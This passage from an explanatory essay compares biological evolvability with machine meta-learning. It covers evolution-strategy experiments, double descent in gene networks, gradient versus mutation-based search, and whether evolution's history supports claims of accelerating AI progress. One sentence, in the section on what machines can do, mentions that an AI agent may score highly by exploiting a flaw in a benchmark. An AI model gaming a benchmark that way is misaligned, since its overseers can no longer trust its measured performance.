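Here ε is a random mutation, B is a simulated robot's final position, and μ is the average of B over all mutants. A second version maximises entropy, another measure of how spread out the behaviours are.

The method found a network with 74,246 weights. About half of its mutations made the robot run left, and the rest made it run right. On average, the mutants travelled 92–94% as far as those from an evolution strategy that rewarded distance alone. Gajewski and colleagues then chose a direction, tried 40 mutants and kept the best. With the entropy version, this mutant went further than MAML's network after its training step. The other version was about level with MAML. Forty trials and one gradient step are not equal work, so the result doesn't show which method is more efficient.

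In a harder task with a four-legged robot, populations from Evolvability ES also evolved faster towards walking in a chosen direction than randomly initialised ones did. Random initialisation is an easy baseline to beat, because the Evolvability ES populations could already walk. A robot trained to walk in some other direction would have been a better comparison.

Gajewski and colleagues rewarded evolvability directly, which nature does not do. They note that evolvability seems to be everywhere in nature but rarely emerges in evolutionary algorithms. Frans and Witkowski, who argue that population-based evolution optimizes a meta-learning objective, saw it rise without a direct reward in their X-and-R world. Their second simulation shows that a population can lose its ability to explore if its environment doesn't change. Genomes lived on a grid of squares separated by worthless ground, and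 could evolve how far away their offspring landed. When the squares' fitness values were shuffled every ten generations, the genomes came to place offspring either on the same spot or 9–10 units away, the distance to the next square. When the values never changed, the genomes evolved to mutate as little as possible.

Frans and Witkowski's results on a simulated robot arm were more mixed. After 50 generations on a new goal, the evolved population had an average fitness of −2.97, compared with −9.98 for one that started from scratch. But the best arm in the population that started from scratch scored −2.24, better than the evolved population's best of −2.96. Frans and Witkowski suspect that the evolved population had stopped mutating a part of the network that still needed improvement.

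### Do larger biological systems generalise better?

Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, applies a newer discovery about neural networks to biology. As a network grows, its error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak when the network has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the network grows further. This pattern is called double descent. Statisticians used to expect that a model with too many parameters would memorise its data, but a very large network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find the simpler ones.

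Frank treats the connections in a gene network as parameters, past environments as training data and new environments as test data. Organisms with more complex gene regulation should then generalise better, so yeast should do better than bacteria in new conditions, and multicellular organisms better still. Older gene circuits should also generalise better than recent ones. Frank thinks that a lineage that crosses a certain threshold stops collecting separate fixes and starts to acquire abilities that work on whole classes of problems.

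Frank presents no new data, and the simulations described above fit the theory poorly. Kouvaris and colleagues' network had well over 100 connections, while the three targets together contained at most 48 numbers. By a simple count, the network was already past the point where the error should peak, but it still overfitted until connections were penalised. Frank could reply that the network needed to be far larger or to evolve for longer. Frank also expects biology to penalise complexity only weakly, whereas Kouvaris and colleagues point out that making regulatory proteins is a real burden on bacteria.

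In Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations, the fittest organism in any generation was usually among the most complex, but it was a different one each time. Organisms about as complex as their environment eventually took over, even though complexity carried no fitness penalty. Frequently changing environments favoured simpler organisms. Since these simulations had no mutation, they don't test Frank's claim that the process of learning leads large systems to general solutions. Comparing yeast with bacteria would be a more direct test, but the two differ in so many other ways that the result would be hard to interpret.

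### What machines can do that evolution can't

Engineers can set an objective for meta-learning that rewards a system for learning quickly, whereas natural selection has no stated objective, so evolvability has to arise as a side effect or through competition between lineages. This should make machine improvement faster. But a poorly chosen objective limits what the outer loop can achieve, and several of the searches described earlier favoured quick gains because people had scored them on short runs. Evolution also produced its very wide range of results without a target, so that range is weak evidence that a search with a narrow target will produce anything as varied.

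Machines can also use gradients, which affects the efficiency of the search more than its direction. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that selecting among very small random mutations of a network's weights amounts to gradient descent with added noise. But in a network with N weights, a typical random mutation changes the loss by about 1/√N as much as a gradient step of the same length, or a thousandth as much with a million weights, and half of the mutations increase the loss.

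In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters without calculating gradients through them, although gradient descent had already done most of the training during pretraining. Many outer loops, including the search that found Lion and the agents that rewrite their own code, don't use gradients either, so the advantage of having gradients applies mostly to inner loops.

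A greater advantage is that machines can examine individual mistakes. Suppose an organism senses 30 yes-or-no signals and should act only when an odd number of signals in some hidden subset are on. Every wrong subset gives the right answer exactly half the time, even if it differs from the correct one by a single signal. Selection on overall success therefore can't favor mutants that are closer to the correct subset, and there are about a billion subsets to try. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, notes that the number of queries needed for such problems grows exponentially. A program with access to individual examples can treat each one as an equation and find the subset from little more than 30 of them. Noisy gradient descent has the same weakness as evolution here, so the advantage belongs to systems that can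 write programs or study their own failures.

Engineers also have a limited kind of foresight. In Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation, an engineer could have tested the networks on the five targets not used for selection, and stopped evolution before the networks began to overfit. Natural selection has no test set, because it can't act on how organisms would perform in future environments.

A biological lineage that fails goes extinct. If each change to a lineage has a 5% chance of being fatal, only about 8% of lineages survive 50 changes. An AI developer who keeps old versions loses only the failed trial, and so can run riskier experiments. But natural selection is harder to cheat than a benchmark, because an agent may survive with a high score by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark, while a bacterium that can't grow in its environment dies out.

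Finally, machine improvements can spread at once between unrelated systems, since anyone can download a new optimizer the day it is released. In a population of a million organisms, by contrast, a mutation with a 1% advantage takes roughly 2,800 generations to spread to everyone, and most organisms can't pass it to another species at all. Theory suggests that sharing matters. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* reports a proof that recombination, which combines changes from different organisms, lets evolution do in few generations what a learner could do with many parallel processors.

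Copying makes each gain more valuable but doesn't necessarily make the next one easier to find. It may even reduce variety, because fewer alternatives remain in development if every developer adopts the same method. In Frans and Witkowski's simulations, evolvability rose only when several lineages survived.

### What evolution changes and most machines keep fixed

Evolution can alter every part of its own process. Watson and colleagues describe how changes in development affect which variants appear, and how changes in relationships between species affect which variants succeed. Even what reproduces has changed, from separate molecules to cells to multicellular bodies. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) argues that complex life could not have evolved without selection at many levels throughout its history.

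Most machine systems have nothing comparable. Even hyperagents, which can rewrite their improver, worked with a fixed language model and fixed scoring. Evolution's long record is therefore poor evidence about what these narrower systems can achieve. These limits could equally mean that machines have plenty of room to improve by changing more of the process.

Changing everything also has a disadvantage. Watson and colleagues warn that without selection for long-term success, evolution seems just as likely to make later adaptation harder as easier.

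### From evolvability to the speed of AI progress

The weakest step in the biological argument for fast AI progress is the claim that evolution sped up as it got better at evolving. People who make this argument infer that AI systems which improve their own learning will speed up too. Evolvability has increased in some lineages over long periods, but nobody has established that the pace of adaptation rose steadily with it. Biologists also disagree about whether selection systematically improves evolvability, though according to *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021), algorithms that improve it could speed up evolution by many orders of magnitude.

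Evolvability and pace can easily come apart. A standard equation in genetics gives the change in a trait's average per generation as the heritable variation G multiplied by the strength of selection β. Dividing by the length of a generation, τ, gives the change per year:

$$\text{change per year} = \frac{G\,\beta}{\tau}$$

If a lineage doubles its useful variation but its generations lengthen from one year to 20, it adapts a tenth as fast under the same selection. Even a highly evolvable population may also change slowly if it is already well adapted, because selection is weak. Lu, Towers and Foerster's proof that selection can favour every meta-level assumes that fitness has no upper limit, which avoids this second problem.

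Defenders of the analogy reasonably reply that the speed of genetic change is the wrong measure. Evolution's largest acceleration came when it produced brains, which can learn in minutes what might take genetic evolution thousands of generations. People then passed on what they had learned, and human technology has changed far faster than human bodies. On this view, a slow outer loop matters because it may eventually find a much faster inner loop. AI developers also avoid several of evolution's limitations because they can copy improvements, keep old versions and test for generalization in advance.

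This reply makes a large jump in AI more plausible. But brains did not make genetic evolution quicker at producing the next invention of that size. They started a separate process that outpaced it, so this is an example of one enormous gain, not steady compounding. It is also a single case, subject to the same selection effect that weakens evolution as an existence proof for AI-generating algorithms. The reply rests mostly on how machines differ from organisms, so the evidence for it must come mainly from measurements of AI systems.
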